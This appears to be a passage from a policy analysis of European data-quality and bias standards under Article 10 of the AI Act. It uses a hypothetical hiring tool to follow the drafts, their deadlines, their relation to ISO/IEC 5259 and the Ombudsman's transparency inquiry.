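Interviews with practitioners suggest that the lack of criteria is a practical problem. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 data scientists, engineers, compliance staff and other practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Several said that models often did well overall but much worse for particular groups. They could try to correct this, but they rarely had clear criteria for deciding when the model was good enough to release. One engineer at a bank, whose managers wanted the model in use, said that the matter "becomes a negotiation rather than a quality decision".

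The participants' teams often tested for bias with improvised scripts, and none of their organisations had a unified set of bias-testing tools that would meet Article 10. Lawyers and engineers also used the same words differently. Legal teams took "accuracy" to mean that a person's record was correct, while engineers took it to refer to statistical patterns in data they had already transformed.

The study by Wang and colleagues had only fourteen participants, recruited largely through professional contacts and industry events. Most worked for large companies, and the researchers could not check their accounts against internal records. The study also did not test ISO/IEC 5259, which might help with some of the problems. One participant said that the technical team had expected the legal team to review certain procedures, while the legal team thought the technical team was in control of them.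 Part 5 of ISO/IEC 5259, which covers who directs and oversees data quality, deals with this kind of confusion, but it would be less help to the engineer at the bank.

Natale calls the existing international standards complementary and voluntary, and does not claim that they can replace harmonised standards, which he describes as prescriptive. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, but they can provide a presumption of conformity, which ISO/IEC 5259 cannot do on its own.

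Natale also describes a map, developed in connection with JTC 21, that links articles of the Act to all the relevant standards. He presents it as a catalogue of "best practices", a term that fairly describes what ISO/IEC 5259 can offer a provider. The hiring company could use the standard to choose its measures, organise its checks and document the results. If 40% of the records in its training data then came from women, the company would still have to convince the authorities that this share was enough.

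## The European dataset standard that followed

JTC 21 is writing a standard that may give the hiring company firmer criteria. The draft, prEN 18284, is called *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* and responds to the Commission's request for standards. A companion draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias. WG 3 is responsible for both.

According to DIN, prEN 18284 will contain requirements as well as guidance, so companies will be able to comply with it, which is not possible with TR 18115. The standard covers the creation and management of datasets, including design choices, data collection and preparation. It also defines metrics and a methodology for assessing characteristics "such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness". It applies to training, validation and test data for any AI technology.

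Those four characteristics are very close to the criteria in Article 10(3), and none of the 23 characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259-2 is called correctness. The drafters seem to have started from the law rather than the ISO/IEC list.

### The June 2025 draft

Ongoing standards projects are confidential, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The best public guide to the draft is an outline that Davenport, the convenor of WG 3, presented in June 2025. WG 3 has worked on the text since then, so the clauses may have changed. The right-hand column below is only an illustration of how the clauses apply to the hiring tool.

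| Clause | Subject | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Dataset governance, including prior planning | The company decides what it needs from the old applications and who approves their use |
| 7 | Raw data | Staff collect and clean the applications |
| 8 | Annotations | Recruiters label each applicant as suitable or unsuitable |
| 9 | Release | The data team issues a documented version to the developers |
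| 10 | Maintenance, including retirement | The team updates the dataset and eventually withdraws it |
| 11 | Use in AI | The developers train the model and test it on separate applications |

Treating annotations separately from raw data is sensible. A woman's job application may record her qualifications accurately even though the recruiter's label of "unsuitable" is unfair. Checking the application against her certificates would not reveal the unfair label.

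Clauses 7 and 8 each have a subclause on poisoning, deliberate tampering with data to make a model misbehave. Both refer to JTC 21's separate work on cybersecurity. Davenport explains that JTC 21 can't easily borrow from JTC 13, another European committee, because the AI Act applies even where the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not.

In clause 11, Davenport singles out the "semantic independence of testing data". He does not define the term, but it presumably means that test examples must differ from training examples in content as well as wording. If someone applied twice with a reworded CV, and one version went into the training data and the other into the test data, the test would be too easy. The medical panel at the 2022 workshop asked for this kind of separation.

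### The division of work with the bias standard

Clause 7.11 of the dataset draft covers removing bias from raw data, and clause 8.12 covers removing it from annotations. Both refer to prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias, which has matching clauses on methods for each. The bias draft also has a process for assessing bias in datasets, measures of bias, and management requirements that connect with the standards on risk and quality management. According to the ETUC, it also covers bias that comes from an algorithm's design.

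Another clause of prEN 18283 covers reducing the impact of bias rather than the bias itself, presumably for cases where the provider cannot correct the data. For example, if the hiring company could not find more applications from women, it might adjust the model instead.

The outline suggests that prEN 18283 will be the main standard for points (f) and (g) of Article 10(2), on finding and correcting bias, while prEN 18284 will cover the rest of the paragraph. A provider that wants a presumption of conformity for the whole paragraph will therefore probably need both. If prEN 18284 came out first, the hiring company could rely on it for collection and labelling but would have to show separately that its bias checks comply.

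The scope of prEN 18283 may also leave a gap. According to the ETUC, it addresses bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, in line with their specifications for the system. If the hiring company tells its developers to favour applicants with unbroken careers, the preference is intentional, but its effect on women who have taken time off to raise children may not be. Article 10 makes no exception for intended biases, so the standard's final wording will need to make clear that such effects count as bias.

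### Why the drafters left out sensitive data

Article 10(5), which now appears in amended form as Article 4a, lets providers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Davenport marked it as "not being standardised currently" because it is a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked specific knowledge and earlier work to build on. He asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled".

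The first reason is only partly convincing. Nobody has to use the permission, but anyone who does must meet its conditions, and a standard could help them do so.

The second reason is stronger, at least for the test of necessity. To find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the hiring company could ask applicants about their ethnicity, guess it from their names or invent synthetic applicants. It may ask them only if the other two methods are inadequate, and there is no agreed error rate at which guessing from names becomes inadequate. Engineers are more familiar with the other conditions, such as pseudonymisation, access controls and deletion, so JTC 21 could have standardised those and left the test of necessity to lawyers.

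The omission matters more now that the Digital Omnibus on AI has extended the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. According to the recitals of the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the permission should apply before the high-risk rules do, so that providers can look for bias while they prepare. Companies may therefore have to interpret "strictly necessary" well before they have a standard to guide them.

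Davenport said he would welcome help on Article 10(5) and on measures of bias. His broadest request was for input on dataset governance and the dataset life cycle. He invited experts to ask their national standards bodies to nominate them to WG 3, or to send him suggestions and papers.

### How far TR 18115 shaped the standard

Governance and the life cycle are among the main subjects of TR 18115, published seven months before Davenport's appeal. In the June 2024 draft, the chapter on data governance alone ran to about eleven pages. The report evidently lacked some of what WG 3 needed to write binding requirements, which is unsurprising for a survey.

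DIN dates the start of its project for prEN 18284 to 5 September 2024, so work on the standard began before CEN approved TR 18115 on 30 September. DIN also has a second entry for the same European project, dated 6 November, the week the report came out. The project was already two months old by then, so the report's publication is unlikely to have prompted it.

TR 18115 could still have influenced prEN 18284 at an early stage. National members had the final draft of the report by June 2024, WG 3 grew out of the team that worked on the subject, and the proposal for the report called for specific European Standards to follow it. But no public source documents direct influence, and Davenport, DIN and the ETUC all describe prEN 18284 without mentioning TR 18115.

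The subjects overlap, as far as headings can show:

| TR 18115 | prEN 18284, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Data governance | Dataset governance |
| Data quality | Raw data and annotations |
| Data, datasets and information for testing and evaluation | Use of datasets, especially independent testing data |
| No separate chapter | Release and maintenance |
| National examples, ethics and a healthcare case | No separate clause |

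This is weak evidence that the report influenced the standard, because both documents draw on the second item of the Commission's 2023 request. The title of prEN 18284 closely follows that item's wording, and two groups working independently might well have covered governance, quality and testing in response to it. The report probably helped prepare for the standard, but most of the standard's visible content seems to come from the Act and the request.

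### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Commission first asked for the AI standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and the Commission issued a new request in mid-2025. JTC 21 gave the new deadline as August 2026 in a presentation that the Council of the EU circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives August 2025. That is probably an error, because JTC 21 still treated the deadline as a future date in September 2025.

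August 2026 was also when the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The European Union gives the delay in preparing standards as one reason for postponing them. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market before the rules apply also get a grace period. If the hiring company sells its tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The recital on this point does not mention retraining on new data, so it leaves open whether retraining the tool every year counts as a change of design.

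WG 3 reviewed both of its drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. According to the ETUC, the group then aimed to submit them to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry, in which national members vote and send comments. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development. On 21 October, Marcelin reported that only one of the requested standards had been published. According to the latest public information in December 2026, prEN 18284 is therefore still a draft.

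EN 18286, the standard on quality management, came first. A provider's quality management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities that keep its products within the law. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard is intended to provide a presumption of conformity with Article 17, not Article 10. The standard's October 2025 draft has a clause on data management, but it is less than a page long.

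The enquiry on the draft standard opened on 30 October 2025 and closed in January. According to the ETUC, the draft failed because too few members supported it and they represented too small a share of the population, and it drew 1,288 comments. JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with disputed points, and the formal vote closed on 11 June. Portail Qualité listed the standard as published in July, but Marcelin dates publication to October.

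Going by Marcelin's date, EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, the enquiry on prEN 18284 would have to open by about the end of 2026 for the standard to be published before the hiring rules apply. A draft that passed its enquiry at the first attempt could move faster. The Commission would still need time to assess the standard, and companies would need time to apply it.

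A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Official Journal cites it, so publication by CEN is not enough. Marcelin calls EN 18286 a harmonised standard but does not report that the Official Journal has cited it. The shop iTeh marked it "Not Harmonized" after the June vote, presumably because it had not been cited at that point.

### European adoption of ISO/IEC 5259

CEN and CENELEC adopted Parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality, as European Standards in May 2025. Adoption makes them national standards in every member country, but it does not change how the AI Act applies to a company that follows them.

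In the foreword to the draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC state that they prepared it under a request from the Commission, and an annex sets out how the draft relates to the AI Act. The European edition of Part 1 has no such statement or annex. ISO/IEC wrote its text for organisations everywhere, and JTC 21 adopted it unchanged.

An international standard can become a harmonised one. The ETUC gives the example of ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, which the European and international committees developed in parallel. The ETUC expects it to support at least part of Article 12, on record-keeping, if the Commission assesses it favourably. But CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management, forward for direct adoption with no intention of harmonising it under the Act, and EN 18286 is the candidate for harmonisation instead. ISO/IEC 5259 appears to relate to prEN 18284 in much the same way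 as ISO/IEC 42001 does to EN 18286.

Chinese news coverage of Part 4 of ISO/IEC 5259 blurs this distinction. On 26 November 2026, the business news service Yicai relayed a statement from China's National Data Administration in *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026). The headline calls the standard, developed under Chinese leadership, an important technical reference for more than 30 European countries. Yicai reports that European bodies have adopted Part 4 and that it will serve as a reference for assessing AI compliance when organisations collect, label and evaluate the quality of training data.

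The adoption is plausible because Parts 1 and 2 were also adopted, although Yicai names no European body and gives no date. The national standards bodies of 34 countries must take over every European Standard, so a single European adoption would account for the figure of more than 30 countries without each government having examined Part 4 and chosen it.

"Reference" is a fair word if it means a source of good practice. The hiring company could use Part 4 to organise the labelling of its old applications and show its records to an assessor. But it could claim a presumption of conformity with Article 10 by following Part 4 only if the Commission had cited Part 4 in the Official Journal for the AI Act, and Yicai does not report such a citation. A citation would be unlikely anyway, since ISO/IEC present Part 4 as general approaches and guidelines, and guidance alone cannot support the presumption.

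### The Ombudsman's request

Because the drafts are confidential, job applicants whom the software will rank cannot see how WG 3 proposes to judge whether data represent them. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make AI standard-setting more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

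The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes the complaint from a civil society organisation that led to Anjinho's inquiry. The complaint concerned the secrecy of participants' names and meeting minutes, and the balance of interests among those who write the standards. CEN and CENELEC are not EU institutions, so Anjinho directed her questions to the Commission. In April 2026 she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

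In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission pointed to its review of each completed standard. By then, the drafters have already made the choices that matter most to applicants, such as whether a provider may set its own tolerance for the share of women in its data. Anyone can comment through a national standards body during the public enquiry, as JTC 21 told the Council, and the vote on EN 18286 showed that an enquiry can force a draft back for revision. But outsiders first see the text when it is nearly finished, and it does not show which alternatives the drafters rejected or why.
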